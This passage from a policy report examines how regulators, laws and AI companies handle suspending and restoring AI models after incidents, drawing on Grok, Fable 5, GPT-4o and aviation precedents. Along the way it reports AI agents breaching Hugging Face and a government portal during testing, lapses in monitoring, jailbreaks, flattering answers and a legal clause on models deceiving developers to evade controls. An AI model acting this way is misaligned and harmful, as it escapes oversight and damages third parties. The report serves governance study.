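The Reuters test required nine people, their own photos and about a hundred requests. Any of the three governments could have run a similar test before restoring Grok, using consenting adults and a connection inside the country, without access to xAI's servers or staff. Such a test shows only how the model responds that week to the requests the testers think of, so officials would have to repeat it after each major update.

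A regulator cannot measure the total number of harmful images from outside, and the company may not know it either. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that X told the commissioner its measures had cut Grok's violations by "approximately half", but the commissioner could not tell what the original total was. For the separate Grok app and website, xAI gave no figures on whether its measures had worked, and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images of adults and minors.

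The commissioner therefore recommended that xAI suspend its image generator until it could show that the safeguards were sufficient. This was a better condition than any of the Asian governments applied, because it depended on results. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the company refused and that the commissioner had no power to force it. The company did agree to quarterly reports with statistics and yearly independent third-party audits. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had the power to enforce their conditions, and could have asked for the same reports and audits before they unblocked Grok.

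Italy's public list had clear advantages over private assurances. OpenAI knew what to do, and users could check whether the new forms existed. The Garante also wrote the conditions before it saw the finished repair, a safeguard that NIST's playbook lacks. But the method suited Italy's complaints, many of which a company could answer by adding a page or a form. A list for Grok would have needed a pass mark for the model's behaviour, such as no sexualised images in 300 varied requests about real people. Even if Grok passed, its failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1 per cent, and officials would learn little about how it handled more cleverly worded requests.

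### Getting round a block

National blocks usually depend on where a user appears to be, so people can often get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. When the three governments announced Grok's return, they gave no figures for how many people had bypassed the blocks this way.

Malaysia's block also left a gap because it was designed to cover Grok but not the rest of X (Bernama, 2026). Grok's account on X posts its images in public threads, so people in Malaysia could still see images it had made for users elsewhere.

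A national block does even less for the people pictured. It makes misuse harder for someone in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't stop a stranger in another country from asking Grok to undress a Malaysian woman whose photo is on X. She depends on safeguards that apply in every country. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI introduced its main technical restrictions on 8 and 14 January, so they were all in place two days before the Philippine block began.

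## What laws and company safety policies require before a model returns

AI laws and company policies contain fairly exact rules on reporting a serious incident but much vaguer ones on bringing a model back. The main exception is a European code of practice, which requires a developer to repair an unsafe model and then repeat its risk assessment. Fewer laws let officials suspend a model than require developers to report incidents. California's and New York's AI safety laws don't give any official the power to suspend a model, so they have no rules on lifting a suspension.

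| Instrument | What counts as serious | Who must hear, and how soon | Who can order a suspension | Rule for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | European Commission | None |
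| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | Nobody new, but the developer must act if the risk is unacceptable | Add safeguards, then reassess the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, some deception by a model | State emergency office, in 15 days | Nobody | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | State financial regulator, in 72 hours | Nobody | None |
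| US Executive Order 14409 | Not defined | Nobody | Nobody | None |

### Which incidents developers must report

The AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, covers only those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

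The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A model could therefore be back in service for weeks before the AI Office receives the final report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

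California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher bar. A developer must report an incident in four cases:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
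- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that under the act companies must report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred, while California requires them to report only incidents that have definitely occurred. New York regulators should therefore learn of some incidents much earlier, since a company is rarely certain in the first few days.

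The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to stop training its latest models for two weeks. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the breach was not serious enough to require a report under the state's AI safety law. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Regulators cannot set conditions for restarting work after an incident they don't know about. GovAI recommends that reporting duties also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

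### Who can order a suspension

The European Commission has the clearest power. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The postponements apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment or medical devices, and not to the duties on general-purpose models. The provisions that matter most for a suspension apply from these dates:

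- **2 August 2025:** developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by restricting or recalling them.
- **2 December 2026:** the Act bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains.
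- **2 December 2027:** the main rules for standalone high-risk systems begin. Those for high-risk AI built into other products follow on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The ban on intimate images covers the kind of misuse that led three Asian governments to block Grok. The ban makes clear what a repair must prevent, but not how a company should prove that the repair works.

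Before issuing an order against a developer, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June 2026, when the US government's letter about Fable 5 did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

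California and New York rely on fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

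The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would also have covered a model's return to service, but the amended act dropped it.

At the federal level, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order has no provisions on incidents, suspending models or returning them to use. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, Representative Don Beyer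 criticised the order's lack of clear guidance on identified threats.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, to suspend Fable 5. The strongest federal power over an AI model therefore came from export control law, which has no procedure designed for repairing a model and restoring it to service.

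Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The scheme was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. If it includes conditions for restoring a suspended model, outsiders cannot check whether a developer has met them.

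The White House has since added another voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies agreed in September to measures on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Audits could provide useful evidence that a model is ready to return, but a company can avoid them by leaving the accord.

### What the laws require for a return

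The Code of Practice has the most developed return procedure. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and add safeguards. Before it proceeds, it must identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they have become acceptable.

This partly fills the gap that Perez found, because it gives the steps in order and outlines the evidence. The developer must also write its criteria for acceptable risk into a safety framework and give the AI Office a copy. That makes it harder for the developer to relax the criteria after seeing how well the repair has worked. The main weakness of NIST's advice on redeployment was that developers could easily do this.

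But the developer chooses those criteria and decides whether its own model meets them. The code generally calls for independent evaluators to test the most powerful models, but does not give the evaluators a veto. The procedure also covers only systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control, so a model that wrongly deleted thousands of customers' files might never have to go through it.

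If the Commission itself orders a model off the market, the Act sets no test for its return. The nearest provision covers talks before such an order, when a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission could adapt this method to end a suspension. The result would resemble the deal that restored Fable 5, except that the developer's promises would be legally binding.

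High-risk systems will have clearer rules once the postponed provisions apply. If a serious incident occurs while a company is testing such a system in real-world conditions, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A system that has had a major repair would therefore have to pass much the same assessment as a new product, although developers can assess most standalone systems themselves.

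The Act also requires a developer investigating a serious incident with a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule is sensible because an engineer who hurriedly retrains a model may destroy the only version that shows what went wrong. The developer can still disable the system while saving a copy.

SB 53 affects some returns indirectly, by requiring a developer to publish a report before it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A heavily retrained model would need such a report before its return, but a model that came back unchanged behind a new safety classifier, as Fable 5 did, might not.

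SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. If a company wrote into its framework what it must prove before restoring a model, California could enforce that promise, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices match the new laws, has headings for detecting, investigating and reporting critical incidents, but none for restoring a model afterwards.

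### When companies say they will pause

The three leading American developers each have a policy on catastrophic risks. These policies are mostly about whether a model is too capable for its safeguards, not whether it has already caused harm, so they describe the conditions for going ahead in more detail than the response to an incident. None of them requires an outside body to agree before a pause ends.

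| Policy | When it provides for a pause | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A model reaches "Critical" before OpenAI has defined safeguards for that level | Defining the safeguards and putting them in place | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Lower risk, or loss of the lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
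| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level without an adequate safety case | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model is at the Critical level for hacking if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

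The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, noted that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI defined stronger security requirements only in the summer of 2026, when Astra might already have been Critical. It let some of Astra's training continue under the new rules in August and confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. OpenAI could therefore meet the first part of the framework's condition for ending a halt by writing the missing standard itself.

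OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A competitor's release could therefore lower the standard a suspended model must meet to return.

Anthropic used to have the clearest return rule of the three. Under the 2025 version of its policy, if a model passed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not protect it adequately, the company would withdraw it and offer a less capable one. The model could return once Anthropic's own leaders judged that it met the written deployment standard, which included tests by people trying to misuse it and a way to fix new jailbreaks quickly.

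In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its firm commitments to pause with the narrower commitment in the table. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace and leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument about training a more powerful model, but it is much weaker for a deployed model that has just caused harm, because the developer can withdraw that model and continue its research. Anthropic could have kept the old rule for redeployment while loosening the rule for development.

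The new commitment depends on Anthropic's lead, so it would lapse if a rival caught up, even if the model was no safer. The policy calls for outside experts to review some of Anthropic's risk reports. Their criticism could embarrass the company, but they can't keep a model out of service.

Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases, the structured arguments that California now requires from driverless-car companies. A model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal body accepts its safety case. The company also plans to review safety cases after release. An incident that disproved part of a safety case would presumably send the model back for approval, but the framework has no separate procedure for a suspended model.

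OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks later, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper's guidelines also cover investigations of misaligned behaviour. A rule on "continuing" would apply to a paused run as well as a new one. But OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

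A rule based on incidents would also cover failures that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. GPT-4o's flattery did not bring it near a Critical threshold, nor would repeatedly deleting the wrong files bring an agent near one. GovAI proposes that the law require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with a follow-up check that they have made the changes. It also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. A regulator could build on these proposals by requiring both the investigation and the check before the model goes back into service.

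## Who should approve a return, and how the cases compare

Grok returned in the Philippines after five days and the Boeing 737 MAX after twenty months, but Cruise never regained its California permits. The table gives the length of each suspension up to the first return, even if that return was partial.

| Case | Trigger | Who suspended it | Length | Root cause known at return? | Who checked the fix | Limits on return | Outcome |
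|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes, 346 deaths | FAA and other regulators | 20 months | Yes | FAA, with expert panels | None once aircraft and airline qualified | In service; separate factory fault in 2024 |
| 737 MAX 9 door plug | Panel lost in flight, no deaths | FAA | 18 days | For the aircraft, not the factory | FAA and airline mechanics | Cap on production | Cap first raised after 21 months |
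| Tysabri | Three brain infections, two deaths | Biogen | 15 months | In outline, but nobody could remove it | FDA | Enrolled patients, repeated checks | More infections; still on sale |
| Uber | Pedestrian killed | Uber, then Arizona | 9 months | Mostly | Uber; Pennsylvania authorised tests | Short loop, low speed, two staff | Unit sold in 2020 |
| Cruise | Pedestrian dragged | California DMV | Never lifted | Yes, for the software | Never reached DMV approval | Safety drivers only | Service closed |
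| Waymo on freeways | Cars entered roadworks | Waymo | About 2 months | Apparently not | Waymo, as far as is public | None reported | Same failure; state ban in November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Flattering answers | OpenAI | About a day to roll back | Partly | OpenAI | Earlier version only | Faulty update withdrawn |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach, privacy complaints | Garante | About 4 weeks | Yes | Garante | Later deadlines, including age checks | Fine imposed, then annulled |
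| Grok in Southeast Asia | Sexualised images of real people | Three governments | 5 to 22 days | In outline | Mainly xAI | Image limits, monitoring | Tests elsewhere still produced such images |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reported jailbreak, no known attack | US Commerce Department | 19 days | For the reported technique | Anthropic and CAISI | Stricter safety classifier | Safeguards held in a later test |
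| OpenAI's tests, early July 2026 | Intrusion into an internal service | OpenAI | 2 days | No | OpenAI | Known routes blocked | Agents breached Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's training, from late July 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | 2 to 6 weeks | Partly | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Monitoring failures disclosed in October |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and their dangers differ greatly, so the table can't show how much outside approval reduces risk. But OpenAI's early July tests, Waymo's freeway service and Grok all returned largely on the developer's own assurance, and each time the problem persisted or something worse followed. OpenAI also rolled back GPT-4o without outside approval, but the rollback restored a version people had already been using.

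### What separates the cases

How long an approver's job lasts depends on whether the hazard remains. Boeing could remove the fault in the 737 MAX, but the drug Tysabri returned to the market with the same danger. Once a regulator has verified a real repair, it can mostly end its oversight. If the hazard remains, the regulator has to keep watching, and it needs the power to withdraw permission for as long as people use the product.

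Most AI failures in the table are closer to Tysabri. The new classifier on Fable 5 blocks a known technique, but Anthropic doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak. Training may make an agent less likely to cheat, but this doesn't show that the tendency is gone. Yet governments have treated such fixes as complete. The Philippines called the Grok issue resolved within days, and the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 without saying what event would bring them back.

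Approving a product can also take far less time than approving the company that makes it, as Boeing found after the door-plug failure and Cruise found after its crash. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 could not resolve the government's complaint that Anthropic had been unwilling to act.

The third difference is whether the conditions were public. The FAA and the Garante published their conditions, while Anthropic and xAI negotiated in private. Private talks can be quicker and can protect details that would help an attacker. But ChatGPT's return to Italy took only about ten days longer than Fable 5's return, so publishing conditions need not cause a long delay, at least when they are as simple as Italy's. An approver could publish the conditions and the pass mark but keep the attack prompts secret.

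### Five possible approvers

Whoever approves a return needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, independence from the developer, and the power to refuse.

| Body | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong if the law lets it demand records | Uneven on AI | Good from developers, weaker from politicians | Yes, where the law grants it |
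| Government testing institute | What the developer allows | Strong | Good from developers, weaker from politicians | None at present |
| Private evaluator | What the contract allows | Often strong | Depends on who pays and who grants access | None without a law or contract |
| Court-appointed monitor | Strong, under a court order | Has to hire specialists | Strong | Through the judge |
| Board committee | Potentially complete | Relies on company staff | Weak | Yes, inside the company |

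The UK AI Security Institute has the skill to evaluate a returning model, but its work on GPT-5.5 shows that an approver also needs access and authority. After the institute jailbroke the model, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and that OpenAI had no obligation to act on its findings. When a model returns after an incident, the final configuration contains the repair, so an institute that cannot test it cannot do its main job of checking whether the repair works.

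Private evaluators have a similar problem. Developers control the scope, terms and time frames of the work that METR and Redwood Research do for them, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face breach.

A court-appointed monitor would be harder for a company to restrict, because the monitor reports to a judge and gets access through a court order. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could in principle lead to one. But a court usually acts only after long litigation, which is too slow for deciding whether the current version of a model is safe. A monitor is better suited to check, over several years, whether a company has changed how it reports and handles incidents.

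A board committee can see problems early and act within hours. Insiders do sometimes refuse approval, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the committee belongs to a company that loses money during every suspension, and outsiders rarely learn how close its decisions were. The committee's approval should therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a return after serious harm.

No single body does well on all four counts, so it makes sense to divide the work. The board committee would reject weak repairs before outsiders spent time on them. A testing institute or private evaluator would then try to break the repaired model, and a regulator with power over the return would make the decision and publish its reasons. The regulator could borrow some of its testers, as the FAA did when it brought in specialists from NASA and the US Air Force for the 737 MAX.

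### Why aviation separates investigators from regulators

In American aviation, the NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that NTSB investigators travel to the site, have full access to flight logs and maintenance records, and can interview staff, but cannot make rules. A separate agency, the FAA, makes the rules.

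Investigators are kept separate from regulators mainly because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. The FAA had certified the original MCAS, and after Uber's fatal crash the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight as well as the company. An agency that investigates its own approvals has a reason to look elsewhere for the cause. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

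Separating approval from investigation also lets a regulator approve a repair before the investigation ends, as the FAA did with the 787 and the 737 MAX, so investigators can keep working without an airline pressing them for an early answer.

The drawback is that an investigator can only persuade. In February 2026 the NTSB complained publicly that a House bill did not fully carry out the recommendations it had made after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided, and it published a comparison of the two. Its simulation had indicated that a better warning system would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

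*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes avoiding this weakness by giving one AI agency both powers. The agency could demand whatever it needed to find the root cause and require developers to adopt the security changes it recommended. This would speed up repairs. But if a safeguard the agency had ordered later failed, it would have to investigate its own decision.

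### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI has incident databases but lacks the investigators who make aviation's databases so useful. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson, the president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault, and it would work separately from regulators' reviews and enforcement.

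The board could also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise the government as well as developers. But its scope is narrower than the NTSB's. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, so the breach of Hugging Face, a private platform, might not qualify. Failures such as Grok's images would clearly fall outside its scope. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill followed in November, amid a series of technology outages.

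Europe has a similar gap. GovAI notes that EU rules on incident reporting don't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. It wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its intruders.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of evidence an investigator would need: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Even with this evidence, the conclusions might be less certain than in aviation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. A metallurgist can usually tell why a bolt broke, but researchers have no equally established method for showing why a model took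 one action rather than another. An approver should therefore not require a complete causal account before every return, and can instead ask for tighter limits when the cause is uncertain.

### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would license private organisations to assess AI developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is the most detailed. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time. This would stop a developer from editing the report before officials saw it, which OpenAI could do with METR's report.

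The bill nearly sets out a procedure for approving repairs. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether they are adequate. But the verifier judges actions the developer "intends to take" as well as those it has completed, so it could endorse a repair the developer has not yet made. The government can order an extra assessment after an incident, or to check that the developer has carried out its corrections. That extra assessment should be compulsory for a suspended model.

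A verifier could not keep a model out of service by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who would decide. The bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk are much the same as those in California's SB 53, so much of the harm in this section's table would not meet them.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for using private verifiers even though governments already have testing institutes, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea, expects competition to improve the methods. Fathom also says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

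Competition could also make verifiers worse, because the developer chooses and pays them and may prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly official review of verifiers' independence. But it also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but with this immunity, the main penalty they face is losing their licence. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the verifier after an incident, so that the developer could not pick a lenient one.

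The regulator would need enough staff to supervise all this. A post on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill on that point. Congress has not passed it, and states have so far taken smaller steps:

- California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, tells a state agency to set criteria for verifiers by 2028. Verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that no developer has to hire one.
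- A companion law requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from certain audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group warned that they would create separate rules for California.
- Illinois's legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of the developers of the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.
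- Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers in April 2026 (Fathom (2026) welcomed it), and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot.

None of these state measures makes a verifier's approval a condition for restoring a suspended model.

### Would strict terms discourage disclosure?

Developers may keep quiet about an incident if admitting it leads to a long suspension. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme that addresses a similar problem in aviation. Pilots and others report their own mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

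The scheme protects the person who makes the report, but it doesn't keep a faulty aircraft flying. AI rules could do the same by reducing fines for developers that report promptly and completely, while basing any suspension only on the danger. H.R. 9477, a House bill sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would do part of this. According to PolicyRisk, it would bar officials and litigants from using material created only for a developer's incident report against that developer. GovAI suggests trying such protections in pilot schemes first.

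The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake can keep flying, while a developer that reports a dangerous model may lose its income from that model even if nobody fines it. Protected reporting will therefore work best for near misses, where the company can fix the problem without a suspension. For serious harm, the law also needs to require developers to preserve logs, give investigators subpoena power, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

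Lenient terms have not produced reliable disclosure either. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and the company learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, through a general email inbox (Johnson). Anthropic was more forthcoming after one of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

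Developers' willingness to report incidents probably also depends on who receives the reports. After Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force put a senior official from the Pentagon, Anthropic's opponent in a long dispute, in charge of designing the process. Developers would probably report more freely to a body that, like NASA, has no power to punish them and no contract to negotiate with them.

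### Rivals with the same flaw

A suspension can seem unfair, and may achieve little, if customers move to a competitor with the same weakness. Anthropic made this complaint when the government suspended Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale. The complaint is a good reason to test competing models too. An FAA directive covers every aircraft of the affected design, whichever airline owns it. Similarly, an AI regulator could take the test that revealed one model's weakness and run it on all comparable models. The FRONTIER Act requires each emergency order to identify the developer it restricts, so officials would need to justify a separate order for each rival.

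A similar flaw in a competitor's model is a poor reason to restore the suspended model without a repair, because the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. The argument is stronger when the competitor is abroad and out of the regulator's reach, because the suspension then prevents less harm while users lose just as much. An approver could reasonably take that into account when the harm is minor and easy to reverse, but should give it much less weight when one more source of help for an attacker could lead to deaths.

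### Suspension as political pressure

Officials who can suspend a model can also threaten to do so for other reasons, as Senator Warner suspected in the case of Fable 5. A proposed law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give more officials such powers. It would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could also order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

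The FRONTIER Act has the best answer so far. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would have to state the basis for each order restricting a model and the conditions for lifting it, then lift the order once the developer met those conditions. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's unexplained order to Anthropic would not have met these requirements.

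The bill could allow both unjustified suspensions and premature returns. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5's suspension, so a politically motivated one could cause harm before it expired. The secretary must consult a specialist official but can ignore the advice. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding of danger, so a model could return without anyone verifying the repair. The FAA, by contrast, kept the 737 MAX grounded until it had approved a repair.

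A better rule would separate emergencies from longer suspensions. Officials could suspend a deployment on their own for a couple of weeks. An independent panel would then have to confirm the danger and the conditions for return, and if it did, the suspension would continue until the developer met those conditions. Aviation has a partial precedent, since the NTSB hears appeals against the FAA's enforcement actions on pilots' certificates.

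Political pressure can also bring a model back too early. The Philippine government offered xAI a favourable reference while deciding whether to unblock Grok. Publishing the test results behind each decision would make such bargains harder.

### Model weights that anyone can download

Every procedure in this section assumes that someone can still switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and no regulator can recall them all. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

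A suspension could still remove the model from the developer's own service and stop the developer from publishing an updated version. That would reduce casual misuse but hardly affect a skilled attacker. Suspending a closed model may also help for only a limited time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, Transformer reports. An ability that officials consider too dangerous to restore might be freely available within a year.

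For these models, the decision that matters comes before the weights are published. A developer could first offer a model through its own service, where it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only after a period without serious incidents. If the model caused serious harm during that period, the approver could let the hosted version return under restrictions but still refuse to let the developer release the weights.

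## How much evidence each stage of a return can provide

During each stage of a return, the developer counts how often people use the model and how often something goes wrong. If the original incident was rare, an early stage will usually pass without another one even when the repair does nothing, so a stage without incidents is weak evidence that the repair works. Better evidence comes from lesser failures, which happen more often, and from tests that recreate the conditions of the incident.

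### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* in each use, independently of other uses, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, such a record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

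In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who come across a complication rate of zero. They credit it to Hanley and apply it when *n* is above 30. The 3 per cent figure for Astra after 100 clean trials, in the section on OpenAI, comes from the same formula.

Suppose a fault in an AI agent caused one serious incident per 2 million sessions, where a session is one conversation or task. The developer would need about 6 million clean sessions to bring the upper bound down to the old rate, and so to show that the rate has fallen at all. Showing a tenfold fall would take 60 million. If the repair had done nothing, 6 million sessions would produce three incidents on average, so a clean record would be surprising, but a first stage of 100,000 sessions would still be clean 95 per cent of the time.

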